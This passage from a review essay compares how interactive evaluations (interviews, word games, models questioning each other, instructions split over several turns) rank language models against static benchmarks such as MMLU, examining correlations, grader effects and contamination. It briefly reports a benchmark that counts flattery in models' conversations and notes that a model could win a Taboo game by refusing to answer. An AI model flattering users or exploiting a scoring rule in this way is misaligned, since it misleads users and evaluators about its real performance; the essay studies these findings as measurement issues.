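Sheppert adds that the models ranked in the same order whichever grader's scores were used to calculate EVD. This is a weak check, because 100 answers across 20 runs is only about five per run, fewer than the number of levels in each. A disagreement between graders also has a larger effect here than in an ordinary test, because a rejected answer ends the line of questioning and lowers survival at every later level.

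### Interviews that start from a benchmark question

KIEval stays closer to the benchmark's subject matter. Yu and colleagues give each round's grade less weight than the one before, so the first of five rounds counts about 2.2 times as much as the last. Early answers affect the score less than in DepthCharge, because a good later answer can still raise the average.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU | KIEval score on MMLU topics |
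|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 61.9 | 86.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 61.8 | 89.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2 | 96.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 52.7 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 52.1 | 87.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.5 | 83.0 |
| MPT 7B | 33.9 | 74.7 |

Yu and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.81 between the scores in the two columns. Spearman's ρ for the ranks is 0.65. Yi 6B drops from first to fourth, and GPT-3.5 rises from third to first.

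Yu and colleagues suspect that Yi's training data included benchmark questions, a problem known as contamination, which may explain its drop better than the conversational format does. They showed the effect by training Llama 2 7B on the test questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The version that hadn't seen those questions got 52.8% of them right and had a KIEval score of 66.3. A version fine-tuned on them got 69.8% right but scored only 56.1 in the dialogue, and one that saw them during pretraining got 76.8% and 51.2. The three versions therefore rank in opposite orders on the two tests. Memorised answers alone can reverse a ranking, and a researcher who didn't know about the training might mistake the result for a difference between breadth and depth.

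The size of the differences also depends on the grader. On ARC-Challenge topics, GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5 a score of 95.5 and Llama 2 70B a score of 84.1. When Claude 3 Opus graded the dialogues, the scores were 98.7 and 96.4. GPT-3.5 ranked higher with both graders, but the gap shrank from 11.4 points to 2.3.

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o gave six models feedback on wrong answers and let them try again, then separately asked follow-up questions. In DepthQA, a set of factual questions about science and technology, the follow-ups asked for details missing from the first answer. The models scored between 0.875 and 0.987 on their first answers, and their accuracy on the follow-ups ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. Their ranking hardly changed, with two adjacent pairs swapping places (Spearman's ρ = 0.89).

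On factual questions, the interview greatly widened the gaps between models' scores but did not change their ranking much. Feedback changed the ranking slightly more on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Llama 3.1 8B ranked fourth of six on the first attempt, with 12.8% correct, and last after two rounds of feedback, with 30.0%. The next two models scored 34.6% and 34.8%, so its drop in rank reflects a gap of less than five percentage points on 500 problems. Correcting a mistake after a hint is also a different ability from knowing more about the subject.

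*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) criticises both of these methods for staying close to a single question and relying entirely on what the interviewing model knows. Its interviewer searches a network of linked texts for new material and adjusts the difficulty as it goes. Correct answers earn 1 point for an easy question, 1.5 for a medium one and 2 for a hard one. The next question is hard if the average score so far is above 1, and easy if it is 0.5 or less.

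This gives the interviewer more control over difficulty than in DepthCharge, since a weak model gets easier questions instead of leaving the test early. But the labels "easy" and "hard" come from instructions to the model that writes the questions, not from how often other models answered the questions correctly. The main experiments measure how much the interviewer's written advice helps a model on a second attempt at the original questions, so they don't show whether the interview ranks models differently.

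### Models that question each other

*LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by having them examine one another. The questioner sees how its opponent did on earlier questions and can return to a weak spot. The questioner must also supply a reference answer and a way to check it. The opponent sees the question only if three other models all accept it. The questioner loses a point if its question is rejected and usually gains one if the opponent gets a valid question wrong.

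The final Elo ratings have a Spearman's ρ of only 0.31 with the models' ranks on MMLU-Pro. But the ratings combine answering questions with writing them, which MMLU-Pro doesn't test. This weakens what would otherwise be the best evidence so far that interactive questioning ranks current models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of its questions correctly but came last as a questioner because the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote. Performance in the two roles correlates at 0.76. Chen and colleagues give no correlation between MMLU-Pro and answering alone.

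With only ten models, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with true values from about −0.4 to 0.8. The models also ran at different reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning switched off and answered only 66.6% of its questions correctly, while several others ran at a high setting. Its ninth place would be hard to compare with an MMLU-Pro result from a different setting.

Chen and colleagues have good evidence that questions written during a test can find real weaknesses. A model that had failed in a domain in the first two games of a pairing failed 31.4% of the same questioner's new questions there, compared with 7.1% in domains where it had made no earlier mistake. When a different model wrote the new questions, the figures were 18.3% and 3.6%, so the weaknesses don't depend entirely on who asks. The same analysis would be useful for DepthCharge because it would show whether a model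 that fails on one path also fails on another in the same subject.

### Arguing against the model's answer

Some tests challenge an answer instead of asking for more facts. *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT* (Abbasloo, 2026) bases such a test on dialectics, which treats reasoning as a movement from thesis through antithesis to synthesis. A model first answers a question and explains its reasoning. A second copy of the model argues against the answer and proposes a different one. The first copy then reads the criticism and gives a final answer.

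Abbasloo ran this test on 21 models with questions from MMLU and GSM8K. Each model's first and final answers are to the same questions, so the subject matter stays constant, unlike in DepthCharge or LivingArena. Every model's final answers were less accurate than its first. GPT-5-chat fell from 96.4% to 56.2% on GSM8K and from second place to fourteenth in a ranking where models within half a point share a place. O3-mini rose from eighth to third on MMLU because it lost only about one point while most others lost many.

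Spearman's ρ between the first and final rankings, calculated from the published accuracies, is 0.73 on MMLU and 0.34 on GSM8K. The GSM8K figure is lower partly because scores were saturated. On that benchmark, 19 of the 21 models started between 93.3% and 97.1%, so very small differences determined their initial order.

These changes of rank are large, but they may not reflect differences in reasoning. The critic is instructed to challenge the answer "no matter what", even if it thinks the answer is correct. The first copy doesn't know this and is asked to update its answer in light of the criticism, so a cooperative model may take that as a request to change it. The test usefully rewards resistance to bad arguments, but since most of the first answers were correct, a model that ignored all criticism would also do very well.

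O3-mini's rise has another explanation. As a critic, it proposed a different answer to only 55% of the MMLU questions, compared with 95% for GPT-5-chat. It therefore faced far fewer objections than most other models. Abbasloo's second measure, the dialectic score, corrects for this:

DS = final accuracy × (0.7 + 0.3 × share of answers opposed)

For O3-mini this is 83.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.55), or about 72. O3-mini ranks eighth on that measure, as it did before any criticism. GPT-5-chat stays near the bottom, so the number of objections alone doesn't explain its fall.

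Abbasloo also had different models write the criticism. GPT-5's final accuracy on GSM8K was 5.4 to 14 points higher whenever the critic was another model instead of a second copy of GPT-5. A ranking in which each model faces its own criticism therefore depends on both finding persuasive objections and resisting them, and a model that is good at finding them makes its own test harder. Giving every model the same objections would remove that problem, and including valid objections to wrong answers would show which models can tell a good argument from a bad one.

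## Which abilities dialogue games draw on

Xu and colleagues explain CK-Arena's results by claiming that interaction among several agents requires different cognitive processes from answering isolated questions. A game's rules are enough to work out what it requires of its players, but it is much harder to find out what a language model does when it plays, and whether that explains why one model ranks above another.

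### What one turn requires

To answer a multiple-choice question about which animal is a primate, a model has to read the question, recall what primates have in common, check the options and give a letter. The test supplies the options, and nothing later in the test depends on the answer.

A turn in Taboo is more complicated. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which player A has to get player B to say "ugly" without using "displeasing", "despicable" or "unattractive". A describes something that isn't pleasing to the eye, and B guesses "eyesore". A now has to work out how the two words differ, and explains that the target is more a quality than a nuisance. B then says "ugly". Comparing closely related concepts in this way is a large part of conceptual depth. A fixed question could ask for the same comparison, but its author would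 have to predict which word B would confuse with the target.

In the undercover game, players also have reasons to hide what they know. The table compares one turn in each kind of test.

| Step | Multiple-choice item | Clue in Taboo | Description in the undercover game | Needs more knowledge of the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the rules and format | Give one letter | Avoid the forbidden words | Avoid the word itself and earlier descriptions | No |
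| Recall features | Of the topic | Of the target word | Of one's own word | Yes |
| Compare with alternatives | The options are on the page | Think of words the partner might guess | Work out the other side's word | Yes |
| Keep track of earlier turns | Not needed | Clues and wrong guesses | Every player's descriptions | No |
| Infer what others know or believe | Not needed | What the partner misunderstood | Who has which word and whom they suspect | Partly |
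| Choose how much to reveal | Not needed | As much as the rules allow | Depends on which side one is probably on | No |

Xu and colleagues are right that the game requires more than a multiple-choice item, which has no counterpart to the last three steps. A model could fail at those steps no matter how much it knew about monkeys and apes. But an extra step changes a ranking only if the models differ in how well they carry it out. For example, if every model kept track of the conversation perfectly, that step wouldn't affect their order.

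Models sometimes fail at steps that need no factual knowledge. In *Game of Questions*, Świat, Hein and Cymanowski (2025) had models play a guessing game in which one asks up to 20 questions and the other answers. Occasionally the guesser started answering questions instead of asking them.

A competitive version of Taboo could help isolate the social steps. *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word, and the defender tries to identify the word before saying it by accident. If the same models played the ordinary and competitive versions with the same words but ranked differently, the difference would be hard to attribute to their knowledge of those words.

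### Eight models on benchmarks and games

Momentè and colleagues looked for the abilities behind both kinds of test. They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Falcon 3 families. All eight averaged above 70% on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. The static tests were MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks in areas such as linguistics, mathematics and common sense.

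The games came from clembench, a suite in which a program passes messages between the players, checks that they follow the rules and scores the result. Copies of the same model usually play all the roles. Besides Taboo and three versions of Wordle, the study included two games in which a player describes grids of characters to a partner. In another game, Private/Shared, a customer gives a service agent information for a form and answers repeated questions from the program about what the agent already knows.

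A clembench score is the quality of a model's play multiplied by the share of games it finishes without breaking the format. *clembench-2024* (2024) tracks that share to separate following the format from playing well, but the combined score loses the distinction. A model that finishes 90% of its games with an average quality of 60 scores 54, and so does a model that finishes 60% with an average quality of 90. The clembench website, *Systematic Evaluation of Chat-Optimized Language Models as Conversational Agents*, describes the score as an indicator of both instruction following and goal-directed conversation.

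Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B scored about the same on the two benchmarks, but their results differed widely in Private/Shared, one of the grid games and two versions of Wordle. Momentè and colleagues conclude that games distinguish between models better than benchmarks do, and that a larger model isn't necessarily better at interaction.

Part of this difference may arise because the study compared models by the ratio of their scores, which tends to be larger on a hard test. A 10-point gain doubles a score of 10 but raises a score of 80 by only an eighth. Games also produce noisier scores because they have fewer items. Version 2.0 of clembench, a later version than the study used, has 817 instances across 14 games, or about 58 per game. If a model wins half of 58 instances, its score has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for a typical MMLU score. Noise also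 spreads scores out, so a wide spread doesn't by itself make a test better at ranking models.

The researchers then tested the same models separately on 11 abilities and used Kendall's τ to correlate each ability with the benchmarks and games. They report that causal and logical reasoning correlated with both benchmarks and games, while working memory and emotional intelligence correlated significantly only with games. Their more detailed results show that the correlations depend heavily on the game. The table gives the correlations with MMLU and Private/Shared. With eight models, τ has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant.

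| Ability test | MMLU | Private/Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Pragmatics (irony, indirect requests and the like) | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Working memory | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Emotional intelligence | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Theory of mind (what others know or believe) | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive flexibility | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Instruction following (IFEval) | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Some of these figures are the opposite of what one would expect if conversation needed its own set of abilities. Pragmatics scores correlated far more strongly with MMLU than with Private/Shared, even though pragmatics is about understanding what people mean in conversation. Theory of mind scores correlated only weakly with the game, even though a player seems to need theory of mind to work out what the service agent knows.

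### How strong the correlations are

Eight models form 28 pairs. The correlation of 0.50 between working memory and MMLU means that the two tests ranked 21 pairs in the same order and 7 in opposite orders. The correlation of 0.62 between working memory and Private/Shared is consistent with 22 pairs in the same order, 5 in opposite orders and one tie. The p-values are about 0.11 for MMLU and 0.03 for Private/Shared. Only the second correlation is significant, but the data can't show that working memory matters more for the game than for MMLU.

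The detailed results also include 77 correlations, comparing 11 abilities with two benchmarks and five games. About four of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, even if none of the abilities were related to performance. The eight models are not independent, since three are different sizes of Qwen2.5.

The correlation of 0.98 between emotional intelligence and Private/Shared is far too strong to dismiss in this way. The two tests ranked every pair of models in the same order, except for ties. But the emotional intelligence test, EQ-Bench, is static. In each of its 60 questions, a model reads a short dialogue and rates how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions (Paech, 2023). If separate questions about feelings can put models in the same order as a conversation game, interaction can't be the only reason the game and MMLU rank them differently. The content of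 the questions may matter more.

Paech also found that EQ-Bench scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with MMLU. For normally distributed scores, that would correspond to a Kendall's τ of about 0.84, compared with the 0.36 that Momentè and colleagues found. Paech's study covered models from 2023 and before, including some very weak ones, and a wide range of ability raises correlations. The finding that emotional intelligence correlates only with games may therefore not hold beyond these eight models.

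The working memory test raises a different problem. A model sees letters one at a time and has to judge whether each matches the one three steps earlier. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found that weak models often do a different task from the one they are given. When told to look two or three letters back, Qwen 1.5 14B compared each letter with the one just before it. Even after ten short practice rounds with corrections, it failed to get two answers in a row right. Llama 3.1 8B, one of Momentè and colleagues' eight models, always retrieved the right letter from one step back but only 17% of the time from three steps back.

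When Hu and Lewis had the models write out the most recent letters before answering, even the weak models improved a good deal. This suggests that low scores on this test come at least partly from misunderstanding the instructions. That would also explain the correlation with the games, which have unusual instructions too. In the detailed results, instruction following as measured by IFEval correlated significantly with all five games, at 0.62 to 0.76, even though the researchers had already excluded models that followed instructions poorly.

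The memory test runs over many turns, as the games do, so the shared format could explain why their results agree. The cognitive flexibility results are evidence against this explanation, because that test also has many turns but correlated weakly with almost everything.

Momentè and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and call the analysis speculative. The tests they adapted were designed for people and may not measure the same abilities in models. They also had models answer without reasoning step by step. Such reasoning would probably help more on some tests than on others, so the correlations might be quite different for models that use it.

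### Games in which the model has to find something out

*GameArena* (Hu, Li et al., 2024) directly compares games with static benchmarks, using 2,240 game sessions between people and five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In Akinator, the model asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify an object. In Bluffing, it asks up to five questions and then decides whether a person's statement is true. In the paper's competitive version of Taboo, the person tries to make the model say a secret word.

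The researchers ranked the models by how often they won. They then replayed each game and asked the model for its best guess at the answer at every step, which gave a second ranking. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with results on GPQA, a test of expert-level science questions.

| Game | Kendall's τ with GPQA, ranking by wins | Kendall's τ with GPQA, ranking by intermediate answers |
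|---|---|---|
| Akinator | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Taboo | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Bluffing | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Most of these figures suggest that interactive games and expert questions rank models similarly. But with only five models, a random order would reach 0.6 about 12% of the time and 0.8 about 4% of the time.

The exception is the ranking by wins in Taboo. Hu and colleagues blame the rules, because a model could win by refusing to answer and never saying the word. The win rates were also very close, from 0.61 to 0.67, and for some models the standard deviation across system prompts was 0.18. The negative correlation is therefore weak evidence that Taboo draws on different abilities.

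Mistral Large 2 won none of its Bluffing games, often because it failed to give a verdict within the five rounds. Yet in the replays, its last judgements were on average 1.53 steps from the truth on a five-step scale from true to false, almost as close as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.47. Mistral often leaned towards the correct answer but didn't commit to it, and when models are ranked by wins, that failure to commit is counted as a failure of reasoning.

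*GuessArena* (Yu, Zheng et al., 2025) tested how well nine models ask questions about specialised subjects. The model sees 30 cards with terms from an industry such as healthcare, and has to identify the secret card by questioning GPT-4o, which acts as judge. A player who halves the number of possible cards with each question needs about five questions. When the card was "pharmacologist", DeepSeek-V3 first asked whether it was related to health insurance, which eliminated several cards, and found the answer on its sixth turn. Qwen2.5-32B asked narrower questions that eliminated only one or two cards each, and guessed wrong on its ninth turn.

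Choosing such questions takes knowledge of how the terms relate, but it also takes planning. The score is supposed to cover both. It is the average of accuracy E, efficiency F and "knowledge applicability" K:

F = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − r)/r))

K = exp(−max(0, (t − r)/r))

Here t is the number of steps the model takes and r is the number a random player needs. F and K depend only on the number of steps, so K doesn't measure knowledge separately. K equals 1 for any model that is at least as fast as the random player. A model that always guessed wrong after half as many steps as the random player would have E = 0, F = 0.88 and K = 1, for a score of 0.63. The nine models' average scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.91.

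Yu and colleagues also tried to separate knowledge from reasoning by prompting models either to reason step by step or with background information about the subject. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved with both prompts, which the researchers take as evidence that the game can distinguish the two abilities. But five of the nine models got worse with each prompt, and the average change for each was almost zero. Models with low scores will often improve on a second run by chance. The experiment is a good idea because it changes what a model has to supply for itself while keeping the game the same, but the results don't show which ability held the models back.

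The comparison between Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B is more informative. In GuessArena, Qwen scored higher in all five subjects under all three prompts, averaging 0.89 against Llama's 0.79 under the basic prompt. Momentè and colleagues had found that games separated these two models when benchmarks didn't. In CK-Arena, however, the two won about equally often. Interaction can evidently reveal differences that MMLU misses, but the size of the difference depends on the game. GuessArena doesn't report a correlation with a static benchmark, so it can't show whether this pair is typical.

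### What "cognitive process" can mean for a model

The term "cognitive process" can refer to something a task requires, an ability in which models differ, or a mechanism inside a model. The rules of a task are enough to show what it requires. Correlations across models can show that the models differ in some ability, but not what mechanism any one model uses.

Correlations across models can suggest that two tasks draw on the same ability when they don't, and can fail to reveal an ability that a task requires. Skill in French and skill in chemistry both tend to improve as developers train larger models on more text, so the two would correlate strongly across models even if each model used entirely separate mechanisms for them. No model could play Taboo in English without reading English, but if all eight models read it perfectly, their reading scores would be identical and could not correlate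 with their scores on any other test.

Models can also do the same task in different ways. Hu and Lewis examined attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier text when it produces the next word. In one trial of the memory task, a part of Qwen 2 72B directed an average of 72% of its attention to the letter it had to retrieve. The highest average for any part of Llama 3.1 70B was 8.5%, although Llama did better at the task. "Working memory" also means something different for models than for people. A person has to keep an earlier sentence in mind, while a model normally has the whole conversation in its input and has to find the right sentence.

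Better evidence comes from changing one factor and comparing the same model's performance. Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) in effect did this in *Language Equality has a Price*, where nine recent models played 14 clembench games in 30 languages. The rules are the same in every language, so the games require the same turn tracking and inferences about a partner. The main difference is how well the model knows the language.

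| Model | English | Irish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8 | 84.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.4 | 76.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 68.2 | 30.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.6 | 40.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 55.6 | 32.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 54.6 | 19.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 50.6 | 16.9 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 21.4 | 6.9 |

Most of the open-weight models scored 40% to 70% lower in Irish, and Nemotron fell from third place to sixth. So a score in an interactive game can depend heavily on knowledge that has little to do with interaction. The Irish translations may explain some of the drop, because language models produced and checked them. Native speakers verified the translations for only six languages, and Irish was not one of them.

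The same results only partly support the idea that size matters less in games. Hakimov and colleagues point out that Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, averages 40.5 across all languages, behind the far smaller Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. In English it beats Gemma and trails Qwen by only one point, so weaker coverage of other languages explains much of its deficit, though its English score is still unimpressive for its size. GPT-5.4's top score of 91.8 leaves little room for improvement, and these games may soon be as saturated as MMLU.

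Researchers can also intervene through training. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a model, each on successful transcripts of one role in one game, and then tested them on the others. They covered 15 roles in nine games, with 585 training transcripts for each role. If all the games drew on one general ability to interact, training on any of them should help with the rest, so the benefit between any two games should go both ways.

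Training a model as the guesser in a version of Wordle helped it give clues in Taboo, but training it to give clues in Taboo made it worse as the guesser in that version of Wordle. Training on a different game sometimes worked better than training on the game itself. In Codenames, where the guesser has to find the words that a clue points to, all 15 trained copies of the model guessed better than the original, but the copy trained as the Codenames guesser improved the least.

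These results make a single ability for interaction less plausible, but the samples are small. Each role had 20 test games, so one game changes a success rate by 0.05. The improvements that nearly all copies shared may also come from something simple, such as learning to follow a required format. The researchers also compared how the models' weights changed. Copies trained on the same game or role changed in similar ways, but this similarity hardly predicted whether training on one game would improve results on another.

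*Don't Say It!* (2026) compares how two open-weight models played Taboo in Italian with different prompts, limits on the words they could generate, and changes to their internal representations. The relationship between following the rules and describing the word well varied substantially between these conditions, so the two are at least partly separate skills. With more models, the same method could show whether a ranking changes when a program takes over only one step, such as avoiding the forbidden words.

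## The same content asked in one turn and in conversation

To isolate the effect of interaction, researchers have to ask about the same content both in a single turn and in conversation. Xu and colleagues came close by turning sentences from the CK-Arena games into ordinary questions.

### Single questions made from the word game

Xu and colleagues generated 5,733 questions of three types from the 7,412 descriptions produced in the games. In fine-grained comparison, the model sees two concepts and a description and chooses the concept that fits better. For example, a description of a barrel full of liquid ink fits "marker" better than "crayon". In cross-concept inference, the model sees one concept and an opponent's description and infers the opponent's concept. Given "crayon" and a description of something that writes on glass and plastic, it should infer "marker". In outlier detection,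 the model sees one concept and four statements and finds the one that doesn't describe the concept. For "tiger", that could be a sentence about a big cat that lives in prides, since lions, not tigers, live in prides.

The answers come from the game records, which show who had which word. For the first two types, Xu and colleagues kept only descriptions that the judges had rated as specific and reasonable. For outliers, they chose statements whose speakers the other players had voted out. This rule is less reliable because players can vote out a speaker whose description fits the majority word. In one published game, they voted out Claude Opus 4.1, which had the majority word, "surfboard", for describing equipment that helps people glide across a surface. If such statements were used as outliers, the answer key would be wrong.

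Accuracy on the questions had a mean Spearman's ρ of 0.87 with win rates in the game, according to the results section of the paper. The introduction gives 0.89. Either figure looks strong, but the comparison seems to cover only the leaderboard's top model and three open models. With four models, ρ can only be 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on down in steps of 0.2. A mean of 0.87 is what one would get if one question type reproduced the game's order and each of the other two swapped one pair of neighbours:

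(1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.87

A random order of four models would reach 0.8 or more one time in six. If the open models were the three from the six-model comparison, their win rates as civilians were within 0.015 of each other, so much of the agreement would come from GPT-5 leading on both tests.

Xu and colleagues use the correlation to argue that the game measures understanding of concepts and not just skill at the game. But the correlation also weakens their claim that the game's results differ from those of older benchmarks because interaction requires different cognitive processes. If separate questions about markers and crayons rank models in nearly the same order as a game about the same objects, interaction has hardly changed the ranking. Any difference between the game's ranking and MMLU's would then come mostly from the subject matter.

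The questions are based on descriptions that models wrote while playing the game and that two judge models then filtered, so the questions cover the features that language models tend to mention. A model might also recognise its own way of describing things. Questions about the same word pairs from an independent source, such as a dictionary or a panel of people, would be a better check.

One published game shows how the format can matter even when a model has the relevant knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 was given the word "tiger" and described a solitary hunter that depends on strength and agility. The judges found this too similar to an earlier description, so the system removed the model from the game, and the undercover side won. Xu and colleagues suggest that the same model could list a hundred features of a tiger if asked, which is plausible, although they didn't test it. Mistakes like this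 lower a model's score in the game but not on single-turn questions.

### One instruction in several messages

A much larger experiment keeps the task fixed and changes how the user delivers it. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. One is a word problem about Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. Eight melt per hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

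In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. In four more messages, the user adds that he is preparing to fight his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before the last message will probably answer three hours, and then has to revise its answer.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, state the condition for a fair comparison formally. Write I(·) for the information in a message that matters for the task. A single prompt q is equivalent to the user's messages u₁ to u_N if

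I(q) = I(u₁) ∪ I(u₂) ∪ … ∪ I(u_N)

and no single message contains everything. Any gap in performance then comes from how the information arrives.

In Laban and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It has the full instruction, reveals at most one piece per turn, and chooses the piece that best fits the conversation so far. The model under test gets no warning that more details are coming. The conversation ends when the model gives a correct answer or the user has nothing left to reveal, and the model's best attempt determines its score. This scoring favours the conversation, since a single prompt allows only one attempt.

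Splitting an instruction also changes its wording, so the researchers added a condition that puts all the pieces into one prompt as a bulleted list. The total loss then has two parts, where P is the average score:

P(original) − P(conversation) = [P(original) − P(list)] + [P(list) − P(conversation)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new wording, and the second is the effect of spreading the same pieces over several turns. The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks, with ten runs per instruction in each condition. Models kept an average of 95% of their original score with the list and 61% in conversation, so most of the loss came from spreading the pieces over several turns.

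### Lost ability or lost consistency?

Laban and colleagues also ask whether models lose the ability to do a task in conversation or just do it less consistently. For each instruction, they define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the model's ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. On average, aptitude was 16% lower and unreliability 112% higher in the conversations than with the original prompts. They conclude that most of the loss is in consistency.

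The conclusion depends a good deal on these definitions. In four of the six tasks, answers are either right or wrong and score 100 or 0. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it solves the problem in only three runs, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability is also 100. Even a large drop in the success rate counts entirely as unreliability, as long as a few runs succeed. The result does show that models can often solve the problem in conversation, but a user who has only one conversation can expect the average success rate rather than the best of ten runs.

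Restating the information at the end of a conversation recovers only part of the lost score. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when given the list in one turn and 59.1 in conversation. The score rose to 76.6 when the user's final message restated every piece. That message contained everything in the list, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation or from how the user introduced the message. Laban and colleagues find that models answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier wrong answers. In the version published at the ICLR conference, Laban and colleagues (2026) add that warning the models about incomplete instructions raised scores by only about 1%.

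### Did the order of the models change?

All 15 models scored much lower in conversation, but that alone says nothing about their order. The published scores make it possible to calculate Spearman's ρ for each of the two steps:

| Task | Original prompt and list | List and conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Summarising documents | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Writing database queries | 0.72 | 0.81 |
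| Describing tables | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Calling software tools | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Solving maths problems | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Average score on all six tasks | 0.94 | 0.91 |

(The rows for summaries and for the average leave out two models that couldn't process such long documents.)

Moving to conversation changed the models' ranking by average score about as little as rewording the prompt did. For database queries, rewording changed the ranking more. Comparing the original prompts directly with the conversations would have made some of the change in that task look like an effect of interaction.

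Conversation clearly changed the order in two of the tasks. When calling software tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cohere's Command A scored 98.1 and 98.4 with the list, but 36.3 and 72.0 in conversation. With about 100 instructions per task, each score has a standard error of at most 5 points, so chance can't explain the 36-point gap between them in conversation. In maths, Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved from eleventh to second because its score fell only from 87.2 to 70.0. Phi-4's score fell from 90.4 to 52.5, which moved it from sixth to twelfth.

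This is stronger evidence that interaction can change a ranking than any of the comparisons between games and MMLU, because the problems and their wording stay nearly the same. But it doesn't show that a single ability determines how well models do in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did very badly at calling tools, was the best of the 15 models at describing tables in conversation. The ranking changed most on school arithmetic and commands to software, which have little to do with either breadth or conceptual depth.

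The values for tools and maths are also low partly because the single-turn scores were so close. With the list, eight models scored between 96.0 and 98.5 at calling tools, so small changes in score could alter their ranking. The gaps between models were far wider in conversation than in a single turn.

### Newer models and training for conversation

The models in this experiment date from 2025 or earlier. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, discussed the models' age, judged the study's conclusions still relevant, and gave it one of the conference's two top awards. Laban's team reran the experiment on models from GPT-5 onward, and The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. Newer models therefore still do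 worse in conversation, but an average drop doesn't show whether their ranking changes.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares how very recent models rank in the two settings, though it tests their behavior, not their knowledge. It checks for faults such as flattery, first in replies to an opening message and then throughout longer conversations. All 15 models tested in both settings showed at least one fault in a larger share of conversations than of replies to opening messages, partly because a conversation has several replies in which each fault can appear. The two rankings had a Spearman's ρ of 0.73, and the four models from September 2026 stayed in the same order. The largest drops were for Claude Opus 4.7, from fifth to eleventh, and Claude Opus 4.6, from sixth to fourteenth.

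The content isn't fixed in this comparison, because the opening messages and the longer conversations come from different sets. The models also continue real conversations whose earlier replies they didn't write, so the comparison doesn't test how they handle their own earlier mistakes. Such mistakes were a large part of the problem in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

Training can remove most of the loss, at least in small models. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on split maths problems. The models first learned to wait or ask for missing details instead of guessing. Each then learned to match, at the end of a conversation, the answers it gave when the same pieces arrived in one prompt. Chen, Wu and Leskovec measure success by the recovery rate:

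R = (score in conversation after training − score before) / (single-turn score − score in conversation before training)

If a model scored 90 with one prompt and 50 in conversation, and training raised the second score to 85, its recovery rate R would be 35/40, or about 0.88. The five models had recovery rates from 0.75 to 1. No stronger model supplied the final answers, so Chen, Wu and Leskovec conclude that the gap comes from behaviour and not from missing capability. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attributing the gap to a mismatch between what users intend and what models take them to mean.

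The training result is convincing for this format, since the models must already have been able to solve the problems. It is less clear how far the new habits extend to conversations that aren't a single instruction split into pieces. A developer could raise a model's rank in a conversational test by training it to wait for missing details, without teaching it any new facts or concepts.

The size of the loss also depends on the task. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) uses the same two-part split for questions that require combining several facts. Without a search tool, spreading the pieces over turns lowered scores by only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. With a search tool, the extra turns sometimes helped, because the model could search again after each message and recover some of the points lost to the new wording. Every search method still did worse overall in conversation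 than with the original question. A loss of 1.5 points leaves far less room for models to change rank than the losses in Laban and colleagues' tasks.

### MMLU questions in the hands of users

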